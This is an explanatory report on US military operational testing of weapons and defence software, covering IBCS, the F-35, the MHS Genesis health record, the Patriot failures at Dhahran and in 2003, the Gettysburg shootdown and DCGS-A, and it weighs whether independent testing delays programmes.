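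The F-35 also depends on ground software called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracks and manages the aircraft's maintenance. In 2023 and 2024 testers disconnected parts of ALIS from each other to see how flying would continue after a breakdown or an attack. The programme has promised that the second release of ALIS's successor, ODIN, will perform better when disconnected. The programme originally meant to move all the ALIS software to ODIN at once but now plans to move it gradually, with a release every six months.

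When the mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them after landing, so the official reliability figures make the software look more stable than it is. DOT&E has asked in each annual report since fiscal 2022 for the aircraft to record every reset.

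### MHS Genesis, a health record system

MHS Genesis is the electronic health record for American military hospitals and clinics. It is mostly commercial software, and staff use it for tasks including prescriptions, X-rays and billing. Although it isn't a weapon, it went through the same kind of operational test. DOT&E's full report is unclassified, so the test is easier to follow than those of IBCS or the F-35.

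The contractor's own tests in 2016 found more defects than expected. The programme manager deferred or deleted 381 of the 1,818 planned test cases. According to DOT&E's *DOD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)*, the manager also waived the entry criteria for the government's developmental test in November, against DOT&E's advice. The first site, Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State, began using the system on real patients in February 2017, before any operational test.

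Users then tried Genesis in a government laboratory from May to June 2017 and completed most of their tasks, but reported about two dozen high-priority faults. The programme resolved or accepted the 14 still open before two larger hospitals started using the system. Testers could not determine in the laboratory how well Genesis would exchange data with other systems, because the programme manager supplied no data for 17 of the 36 connections they had planned to assess. DOT&E reported in its fiscal 2017 entry that most of the others did not meet their specifications.

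The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Pentagon test organisation, ran the operational test between September and December 2017 at Fairchild and two naval facilities, Oak Harbor and Bremerton. Staff treated patients as usual while testers watched or, to protect patients' privacy, relied on interviews and screen recordings. DOT&E's *Military Healthcare System (MHS) GENESIS Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E) Report* (2018) gives the results for 197 kinds of task, such as admitting a patient or managing vaccine records.

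Staff could do 110 of the 197 tasks satisfactorily, or 56 per cent. A task counted as satisfactory only if at least 90 per cent of attempts succeeded and nobody reported a severe fault. Staff could still do many of the failed tasks some of the time, so the figure does not mean that 44 per cent of attempts failed. Results varied a lot between departments. Laboratory staff managed two of their 13 tasks, while pharmacists managed 11 of 15. Logging in took between three and 20 minutes.

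Staff gave Genesis an average of 37 out of 100 on a standard usability survey, where 70 is acceptable. The score was about five points lower during the trial than when each site first used the system, so practice wasn't making it easier. Two-thirds of staff said they needed more training. By November the first four sites had sent the help desk more than 14,000 requests. DOT&E found Genesis neither effective nor suitable and recommended that fielding stop until testing was complete and the programme had fixed the faults.

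The programme postponed the trial at the fourth site, Madigan Army Medical Center, and spent the first three months of 2018 on repairs. It closed more than half of the incident reports from the first three sites, and the contractor upgraded the core software in April. Testers went to Madigan in June and July. DOT&E's *DHMSM* entries for fiscal 2018 and 2020 give the results of the retests.

| Trial | Where | Tasks done satisfactorily | Usability (out of 100) | New severe incident reports |
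|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2017 | Three smaller sites in Washington State | 56% | 37 | 156 |
| June–July 2018 | Madigan | 45% | 40 | 254 |
| January–February 2020 | Four sites in California and Idaho | 78% | "Marginal-low" | About 50 |

Madigan is a larger hospital with specialist departments that the first three sites lacked, so its staff tried parts of the software that nobody had yet used in a trial. The drop to 45 per cent therefore does not show that the repairs made the software worse. Genesis worked well in 18 of Madigan's 70 clinical areas, and staff reported no major outages. The later rise to 78 per cent probably came from both better software and a different set of hospitals and clinics.

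After the 2020 trial, DOT&E judged Genesis effective for basic work in conventional clinics but not for some specialist clinics and business functions. It still judged the system unsuitable. For example, 13 per cent of patients' allergy, immunisation and medication data did not transfer correctly from the old systems.

The system reached all major military medical facilities by March 2024. The latest evaluation covers its billing component, which testers assessed in May 2023 and DOT&E reported on in February 2025. Staff could register patients and record their care, but the component was neither effective for the whole billing process nor suitable for use. Front-desk staff often failed to capture details that billing staff needed later. The programme had addressed several of the findings by the time of the report and planned another test for fiscal 2026.

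### The kinds of fault that realistic use exposes

Many of the problems that users report in an operational test have causes other than software defects. After the Madigan trial, the programme and the Defense Health Agency sorted 388 open high-priority incident reports on Genesis by cause. They attributed 10 per cent to software defects, 32 per cent to gaps in users' knowledge and 25 per cent to system configuration, while 20 per cent called for enhancements. Both organisations had an interest in not blaming the software, but even if the true share of defects were three times as high, most of the problems would have other causes. A programmer checking code against its specification would be unlikely to notice those problems.

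Integration faults appear when a system has to work with others that its developer doesn't control. In the 2016 trial, IBCS tried for the first time to work with a Marine Corps air command centre. The two exchanged data over Link 16, a military radio network, and IBCS had significant problems with duplicate tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. Every outgoing Genesis connection that testers evaluated violated a specification or a standard. Some patients' records showed the wrong date of birth, which is especially dangerous for newborns. Sites could also interfere with one another. Testers attributed a three-hour outage during the trial at Fairchild and Oak Harbor to Bremerton starting to use the system.

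Workload problems are easy to miss when a test only checks whether functions work, because a function can work and still take too long. Pharmacists using Genesis could do most of their tasks, but filling a prescription took 45 minutes or more on average, compared with 15 to 20 minutes before. Some doctors and nurses worked overtime and still saw fewer patients.

IBCS had the clearest false alarms. For most of the long missions in 2016, the workstations showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to tell which track was real. A developer who counted only detections would give such a system a perfect score, because the real aircraft was on the screen.

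Some faults need time to show themselves. If a system aborts at a constant average rate, its chance of running for *t* hours without aborting is

chance = e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average number of hours between aborts. The 6 per cent chance of IBCS completing 72 hours corresponds to an *m* of about 26 hours. A system like that would get through a two-hour demonstration about 93 per cent of the time, so visitors would usually go home impressed. The 90 per cent requirement corresponds to about 680 hours between aborts. Even the entry requirement of 31 hours, which IBCS missed, would have given only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the three days.

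A trial of three 72-hour missions is long enough to expose a system that keeps crashing, but it can't establish that a system meets the requirement. A system with only a 60 per cent chance of completing each mission would complete all three about a fifth of the time.

A simulated cyberattack tests the people defending a system as well as its code. Scans had already revealed hundreds of severe vulnerabilities in Genesis before the trial at Madigan. In 2018 a military red team attacked successfully three times, once as an insider, once from close by and once as an outsider, which showed that an enemy could use such weaknesses. In an earlier exercise at the data centre, the defenders responded slowly because their emails to each other took up to eight hours to arrive, even between people across the hall. Security controls between the government's network and the contractor's caused the delay,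 which no scan would find. Response times improved once the staff changed their procedures.

### What if the developers already knew?

One objection is that independent testers often report what the developers could have told them. When the 2018 report came out, the head of the Genesis programme told Federal Times that the testers had given "exactly the recommendation that we would have given ourselves" (*DoD's new electronic health system deemed neither effective nor suitable*, 2018). The team was already working on the faults and had not planned to field the system at more sites until 2019. If so, the recommendation to delay fielding changed little by itself.

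The Army knew about 32 severe faults in IBCS before soldiers began the 2016 trial, and the F-35's TR-3 problems show that developers and customers can stop a bad delivery without an operational test.

But the developers' lists of known faults were incomplete. After the Genesis team had closed more than half of its first batch of incident reports, staff at Madigan produced 298 new ones. Soldiers found new faults in IBCS in 2022, even though the Army had just split the test because of the faults it already knew about. On the F-35, operational pilots found broken functions that the contractor's regression tests should have caught.

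A list of faults also doesn't show how much they matter. Developers may know that a workstation sometimes freezes without knowing that soldiers will need 13 minutes to restore it during an attack. In February 2016 the Army had the list and the abort rate, but it was still heading for a production decision in November. That decision went on hold only after the trial, though the bad July software may also have contributed.

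Independent testers can also check whether a repair has worked. By November 2019 the Genesis programme had addressed 79 per cent of the incident reports from the initial test, according to DOT&E's entry for fiscal 2019. Testers retested some of these reports in 2020 and confirmed that 80 per cent of those were closed, leaving about one in five unconfirmed.

Published test findings help outsiders most, because outsiders don't have the developers' list of known faults. Reporters knew to ask about the software faults in IBCS because DOT&E had published its findings. They asked the Army for weeks before they received a statement, according to Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti-missile command system* (2017). In response to the 2020 verdict on Genesis, Congress ordered a further assessment of its training and of how the programme managed changes. In that assessment, 72 per cent of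 those surveyed rated the training poorly, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2021 entry.

This benefit shrinks when the findings are secret or late. The armed services committees had only brief access to the classified F-35 report of February 2024, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production about a month after DOT&E issued the report.

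## Which failures did testing miss, or report without effect?

No test before the 1991 Gulf War seems to have exposed the rounding error that kept a Patriot missile battery from firing at an incoming Scud. This is the clearest miss among four well-documented cases. In the other three, someone had already seen at least part of the problem. Exercises before 2003 had shown that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked badly, and Patriots then shot down two friendly aircraft. The cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024 while its combat system was partway through testing. The Army deployed part of an intelligence system, DCGS-A, within months of a failing verdict.

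### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

Once the Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next. It then processes radar signals only from that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the missile is there, the battery can track it and fire. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, it filters out the real missile.

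The calculation needs an accurate time. The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011…), just as a third never ends in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits and dropped the rest, so each tick came out short by

0.1 × 2^(−20) ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

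In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks, and the error grows to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelling at GAO's stated speed of 3,750 miles per hour covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table, excerpted below, gives 687 metres, which implies a slightly faster missile.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
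| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot loses track of a Scud when its range gate has shifted by half, which takes about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army designed the Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries mostly stayed in permanent positions, and their targets flew at about Mach 5. The Army had not expected the system to be used this way, and it ran an endurance test only after the war.

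A test that followed the original plan would hardly have shown the fault. After four hours the clock would have been wrong by 0.014 seconds, which moves the gate about nine metres for a Mach 2 target, too little for anyone to notice. A longer test would have needed little more than a battery left switched on for a day or two and some simulated Scuds, but the plan for using the Patriot gave testers no reason to run one. Under the classification used earlier, this fault was never tested.

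The Army's response after it learned of the fault is harder to excuse. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot's programme office learned from the Israeli data that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Officials did not calculate this, and they assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries for so long.

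Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting a Patriot resets its clock and takes 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours would probably have kept the gate on the target.

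### Friendly aircraft in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the American and British inquiries. The American board found that the battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The board thought the aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working.

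The British board criticised the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the rules for opening fire, and unrealistic training. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, so the crew could reasonably have waited, and the system might then have classified the aircraft correctly.

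In a second incident, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but killed no one.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had certainly or probably stopped every one. They had also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements were mistaken. This matches the 18 per cent fratricide rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

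The task force found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Both would make sense in a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time to think, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. According to MIT Technology Review, the screen displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, which gave a doubtful operator little help.

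The crews were also out of practice with aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills for keeping track of everything in the sky had "atrophied". Those 12 years began around the time of the Gulf War, and the Army may have overcorrected in response to Iraq's Scud missile attacks.

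### What was already known about identification

The main technical safeguard for a friendly aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded radio signal and the aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. Mode 4, the version in use in 2003, performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board also wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had properly fixed the problem.

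GAO wrote in 1995 that the need for better identification had been confirmed by studies and incidents since the Gulf War, including the fatal friendly-fire shootdown of two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq.

So the IFF weakness was a known fault that was ignored. Testing may have missed the misclassifications, since the task force's summary mentions no earlier test in which a Patriot mistook a returning aircraft for a missile. This difference matters for judging testers, because more IFF testing before the war would have confirmed what the Army already knew, while a test of how the Patriot classified descending aircraft might have revealed something new.

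Flying enough real aircraft past a Patriot to produce a friendly shootdown would not have been practical. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a trial with 200 friendly sorties would have had roughly a 1 per cent chance of producing one. That assumes every flight was equally risky, but a few angles of approach were probably much more dangerous than the rest. Testers could have searched for those angles in a simulator. DOT&E wrote in its 2005 entry on the Patriot that judging a whole battalion required simulators connected to the real equipment and loaded with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The equipment for such a test may not have been ready before the war. Even without producing a shootdown, testers can measure how often a radar fails to recognise a friendly aircraft, which happens far more often and is one of the steps that lead to a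 shootdown.

The exercises had already provided some evidence of that kind. The task force does not report how often IFF had failed in them or who received the results. The failures may have been tolerated so easily partly because an IFF failure in an exercise kills nobody.

### The Gettysburg and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The crew of the second accelerated, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles like those the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been firing at the ships that night.

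The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account of the Navy's investigation. The cruiser fought with Aegis, a combat system that detects and tracks targets and controls the ship's missiles. Three other systems should have told the crew which aircraft were friendly:

- IFF, by now in a newer version called Mode 5.
- Link 16, the military radio network, over which friendly aircraft report their positions.
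- The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which pools radar and IFF measurements from several ships and aircraft so that they all see the same tracks.

All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to Shukla. In the week before the shootdown, the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day. There were five more in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. Some sailors told investigators that IFF data did not always match the CEC tracks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The people on watch did not know that IFF had failed.

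The investigators held the captain responsible. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen.

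The Navy's short public account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor teamwork across the group and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. It does not mention equipment. Yet Navy officers told reporters on the same day that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. That spending is hard to reconcile with a purely human cause. Both explanations can be true, because working equipment might have prevented the mistake and a better-trained crew might have caught it.

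### What the test reports had said about Aegis

The public test reports contained no clear warning of this fault. In August and September 2023, the Navy's testers had the Gettysburg's crew track manned aircraft and simulate shooting at them, a task close to the one that went wrong 16 months later. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for fiscal 2023 describes the test but gives no verdict on effectiveness, because there was not enough data yet. It also mentions stability problems in the software for the ship's displays and radar. The programme still had no approved test master plan.

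The link between Aegis and CEC had received even less attention. A test of the two together began in July 2023, but according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* entry for that year, it was inadequate. The right missiles weren't available and the E-2D, a radar aircraft in the network, was unreliable, so the testers had to drop several planned events. The Navy expected to finish in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2024 entry of the same title records no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships that year and gives a new completion date of fiscal 2026.

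Some older findings pointed in the same direction. In 2014, DOT&E reported that Mode 5 IFF had deficiencies when Patriot and Aegis used it to interrogate aircraft, and that both systems needed more joint testing. The details were classified. DOT&E also found that CEC on the E-2D often showed several tracks for one object. A 2019 retest departed from its approved plan, so it could not establish whether the Navy had fixed the problem, though some of the deficiencies seemed to be gone.

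DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* entry for fiscal 2017 could also have given a careful reader confidence, because it reported that CEC still looked effective and suitable with the Aegis software of the time. But the Gettysburg had newer Aegis software, and nobody had completed an operational test of CEC with that version.

The Navy meant its evaluation of that software to inform decisions about deployment. DOT&E first expected the evaluation to end in fiscal 2024, then by December 2024, the month of the shootdown. The Truman's strike group left port in September 2024. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for fiscal 2024 still reports too little data to judge effectiveness.

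Three months after the shootdown, the Navy tested the Gettysburg's sister ship Chosin, which had the same version of Aegis. For part of the test, the Navy linked Chosin to a destroyer through CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for fiscal 2025 reports that mechanical trouble on Chosin cut the test short, but that the tracking exercises still "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC". The evaluation should now finish in fiscal 2027.

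The Chosin test is the best evidence that a feasible trial could have found something in time, because it needed only two ships and some aircraft or other targets to track. But DOT&E does not describe the issues found, and they may not include the IFF fault. The testers also had an advantage over anyone testing in 2023, because they knew a cruiser had just shot down a friendly jet.

If IFF failed at random 11 times a day, a four-hour exercise would have an 84 per cent chance of including at least one failure. So if the fault was already that frequent in August 2023, it probably occurred during the tests on the Gettysburg. It may have been rarer then, or the testers may have recorded it in a classified report. By December 2024 the crew was logging the fault several times a day, so no test was needed to find it.

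### DCGS-A and the part the Army kept

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) is software that helps intelligence analysts combine reports, images and intercepted signals into one account of the enemy. The version the Army tested in 2011 and 2012 brought together previously separate tools and put some of them, including the software that combined the data, in a secure area for top-secret material.

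The first test took place in a laboratory in Arizona in August and September 2011. Operators could carry out all the key missions, though they had to combine some kinds of data by hand. An essential function failed every 3.8 hours on average, while the requirement was 160 hours, and software caused 15 of the 16 essential failures. DOT&E knew the laboratory was unrealistic but still judged the system mature enough to enter production before a full operational test.

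In the laboratory, a single secured door connected the top-secret area of DCGS-A to the rest of the system. When a brigade used the system in the field at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012, soldiers separated the two areas with razor wire and guarded entrances. Most of the data that analysts needed to combine was outside the wire, but the software for combining it was inside. Because people had to keep walking back and forth and data had to pass through a security filter, the analysts could no longer properly put together a single picture of the enemy.

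DOT&E found DCGS-A not effective, not suitable and not survivable. The Army's own test command rated it slightly higher in its August memo, which called it "effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable", according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012).

The Army then removed the top-secret area, corrected the critical security weaknesses and called the remainder Release 1. In November DOT&E wrote that Release 1 would give soldiers capabilities at least as good as those they already had. The Pentagon approved full deployment in December 2012, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for fiscal 2013. The Army also defended the system in public. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Colonel Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer in Afghanistan, told journalists that DCGS-A had met his requirements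 there.

Pendall's experience is evidence, but the testers had given the newest version a failing assessment, and his account does not rebut their findings at Fort Stewart. The comparison with the existing systems is a better argument, because holding back Release 1 until it meets every requirement does not protect soldiers if what they already have is no better.

However, the Army overcame the verdict partly by dropping some of the capabilities it had planned. Release 1 left out the semi-automatic software for combining data that had been in the top-secret area, so analysts did more of that work by hand. The release also failed to meet the requirement for exchanging top-secret information. DOT&E recommended that the Army run an operational test of every release it meant to deploy.

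The top-secret tools returned in Release 2, which soldiers tried out in May 2015. In January 2016, DOT&E judged the release effective and suitable, but still not survivable against cyberattack because the Army's network was vulnerable. DOT&E also reported that users rated its usability as "low-marginal". The 2012 verdict kept the worst part of the system out of use for about three years and led to a better version, but it did not stop the Army from fielding the rest.

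### How faults get through

The tests in the Dhahran and DCGS-A cases each left out a condition, but for different reasons. The Army misjudged how crews would use the Patriot, so a test that faithfully followed its expectations would have repeated the mistake. With DCGS-A, the Army knew what a field headquarters looked like but tested in a laboratory with a convenient door. Adding wire and a guard to that test might have revealed the problem nine months earlier. GAO found in the early 1990s that military software projects had made similar errors, such as testing against inaccurate models and not testing the whole system together.

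Interactions between systems are harder to cover, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of systems. Five systems mattered in the Gettysburg shootdown: Aegis, CEC, IFF, Link 16 and the E-2D. They form 10 pairs, and a new version of any one system means testing four pairs again. The systems do not all share a programme, budget or software schedule. A joint test also needs everything to work on the same day, and in July 2023 an unreliable aircraft and a shortage of one type of missile spoiled one such test.

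The software also changes after the test. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and each change put a battery out of action for an hour or two. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that the Navy and Lockheed Martin sent software updates to destroyers during the fighting in the Red Sea, while the ships were shooting down Houthi missiles and drones. Each change can introduce a fault that was not there during operational testing. But requiring a full operational test before every update would have further delayed the correction at Dhahran, which already arrived a day late.

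To assess the risk of rare events, testers usually have to look for the more common failures that lead up to them. Finding these failures is useful only if somebody acts on the results, and the history of IFF is discouraging. GAO raised problems with IFF in 1995, the Defense Science Board did so in 2005 and DOT&E in 2014, and the Gettysburg's crew was still recording failures in 2024. These were not all the same fault, as Mode 5 is newer than the Mode 4 equipment that failed in Iraq. Progress may have been slow because IFF only works if the radar and the aircraft both work, and they often belong to different services, so no single programme office could have fixed it.

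The officials who approved DCGS-A had the test office's verdict and could explain why they accepted the risk. Nobody seems to have made a similar decision about the Gettysburg. The Navy had not finished testing the ship's combat system, the ship had trained little with its group, Link 16 kept dropping out and IFF failed every day. Each problem might have been tolerable by itself, and different people knew about different ones. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

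## Does independent testing slow weapons down, and what happened when it was cut?

Studies of delayed weapons programmes mostly attribute the delays to faults in the weapons, not to the tests that revealed them. Critics of testing have a stronger case about timing, because many tests come too late for faults to be fixed cheaply. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. A year later, GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, but it reported no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result.

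### The case against the testers

According to GAO, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that the test office was hindering acquisition reform. The panel complained of unnecessary oversight, overly detailed reports, too little freedom for the services in how they tested, and limits on contractors' participation in operational tests.

Hegseth made a similar argument in a memorandum of 27 May 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that did not help the department field the best systems quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. That November he announced an overhaul of the whole acquisition system. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech quoted by Military Times. In other words,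 the department would accept a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon so that troops would spend less time without one. In his memorandum on the overhaul, he called for less test oversight, simpler test requirements and more modern test facilities, according to GAO.

A serious argument behind this is that an initial operational test needs trained troops and weapons from the production line, so it can't start until the design is almost settled, when repairs are slow and expensive. By then the contractor and the programme office have been testing for years, and the independent testers may only confirm what the developers already know. The head of the MHS Genesis programme said this about the verdict on that system.

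Requirements also go out of date, so a weapon that fails one written years ago may still be what troops need today. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities.

Waiting can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a unit without the imaginary anti-drone vehicle stops two of every ten drones, a unit with a faulty version stops five, and a unit with the repaired version stops eight. If the repair takes a year, troops who wait for it spend that year stopping two drones in ten when they could have stopped five. Waiting makes sense if the fault itself does harm, such as by making the vehicle fire at friendly aircraft. It may also make sense if repairing hundreds of vehicles in the field would take much longer than repairing a few at the factory.

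But the law already allows early fielding, as the Army showed with DCGS-A. Without a realistic trial, nobody would know whether the faulty vehicle stops five drones in ten or only one.

### Why programmes run late

DOT&E (2014) studied 115 delayed programmes. The delays ranged from six months to 15 years, and most had more than one cause. The most common cause was a performance problem in the weapon, revealed by testing. Problems in conducting the tests contributed to delays in 26 programmes, or 23 per cent. An earlier version of the analysis, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, gives examples of such problems, including unavailable ranges and faulty instruments.

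DOT&E also found that performance problems made delays longer, but it found no statistical evidence that problems in conducting tests did. Delays were longer when the problem turned up in an operational test than in a developmental one. That supports the critics' point about lateness. Like the critics, DOT&E attributed the difference to the design being set and harder to change by the time of an operational test.

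DOT&E was judging its own work, so outside evidence matters here. Military Periscope (2011) described an independent team's review of 40 major programmes with significant delays. Only seven had delays related to testing. Michael Gilmore, then the test office's director, and Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, signed the memo on these results. Carter's signature makes the result more credible, since weapons buyers had more to gain from blaming the testers.

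GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes what is probably the same review. The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned it in 2011 after programme offices complained that testers imposed undue requirements. The reviewers found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, costs or delays.

The findings of these studies depend on what they count as the cause of a delay. If a trial shows that a gun jams and the programme takes a year to fix it, the test office attributes the delay to the gun. But without the trial, the programme would have stayed on schedule and delivered guns that jam. Testing therefore does delay weapons in a sense that matters to a programme manager, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how serious the fault was.

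The studies also leave out the time that programmes set aside for testing from the start. A planned six-month trial may postpone delivery by six months, but it doesn't count as a delay. A study of late programmes also wouldn't show how often programmes with equally demanding tests finished on time.

A late production decision also doesn't necessarily mean that a weapon reaches troops late. DOT&E (2018) lists the Patriot PAC-3 missile system as at least 17 years late in reaching full-rate production, because of its performance in operational tests and for programmatic reasons. In 2002 the system failed to meet all its key requirements in its initial operational test. The Army put off the full-rate decision but kept buying missiles, and it used Patriot in Iraq in 2003.

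Patriot did well there against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, so the critics are right that a weapon can miss some of its requirements and still be worth having. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in the same war, and the Army later modified the software to address problems from both the test and the war.

Operational testers are sometimes the ones using more current assumptions. In the Sergeant York trials, the operational test reflected what Pentagon officials considered the current helicopter threat. Whether an operational test is out of date depends on who chose the threats and how recently.

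The T-7, a new Air Force training jet, shows that production can begin before testing ends. The Air Force decided to begin production in April 2026, although most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). GAO attributed the delays largely to extra engineering analysis and a shortage of flyable aircraft, which was caused by maintenance staffing problems and a lack of spare parts.

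### Disputes between testers and programmes

In 2014 some members of Congress tried to require the test office not to "unnecessarily impede" programmes' schedules or raise their costs. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that the attempt failed. But the statement accompanying that year's defence act required GAO to find out how often the office and the programmes had serious disputes.

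GAO asked service officials which programmes had had significant disputes with the test office between fiscal 2010 and 2014. They named 42 of the 454 programmes the office oversaw, or 9 per cent. GAO studied ten of the most serious cases and found that the test office had valid and substantive concerns in all of them. The services still thought that some of the tests the office wanted went beyond what was necessary and took too little account of limited test resources.

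Three of the ten disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule, or were likely to. Resolving the disputes over the F-35 and a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. The third, over the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, was about whether the Navy could put off survivability testing for several years to keep to its deployment schedule. It was still unresolved when GAO reported.

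The services chose the 42 cases and had no obvious reason to leave out their grievances, so the figure probably doesn't undercount open disputes by much. It is less useful as a measure of unnecessary testing, because it may leave out programme managers who quietly agreed to an expensive trial to get a test plan approved. GAO's study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that serious disputes were uncommon but could be expensive when they involved very large programmes.

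### Testing earlier instead of testing less

Operational tests repeat some earlier work, partly because weapons arrive for testing with known faults that programmes haven't fixed. But DOT&E found in an older analysis that operational tests also exposed significant problems that developmental tests had missed or could not have revealed.

The same analysis found that early operational tests revealed new problems at a higher rate than the initial operational test did, as would be expected if early tests find the obvious faults first. This also suggests that programmes could find problems sooner by having soldiers test unfinished equipment, as the Army did with IBCS in 2016.

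In 2011, Gilmore argued that earlier testing could save money. The Army had spent more than $1 billion a year since 1996 on programmes it eventually cancelled, not counting its largest failure, the Future Combat System. Gilmore noted that the study behind this figure did not list testing among the causes. He argued that earlier and more thorough testing might have revealed the problems while they were cheaper to fix, or allowed officials to cancel sooner.

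GAO reached a similar view in a December 2025 report on how the Pentagon could modernise its testing. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" for programmes that had started with unrealistic plans. When a test reveals faults that the plan didn't allow for, the schedule slips, but the original problem was the optimistic plan. GAO also agreed with part of the critics' case, writing that traditional testing helps troops understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed up development.

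GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with four practices that it had seen in leading companies:

- involve testers from the beginning, including in the plan for buying the weapon;
- test in repeated short cycles and change the design between them;
- give testers the digital twin (a computer model of the particular product) and the digital thread (the linked record of its design and test data);
- keep asking users what they think as the design changes.

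The rules for software and urgent purchases already included some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon's operational testing policy directed programmes on every route to involve testers in acquisition planning, but it did not specify whether testers should get the digital models. GAO also examined eight programmes and found no evidence that they had implemented the practices.

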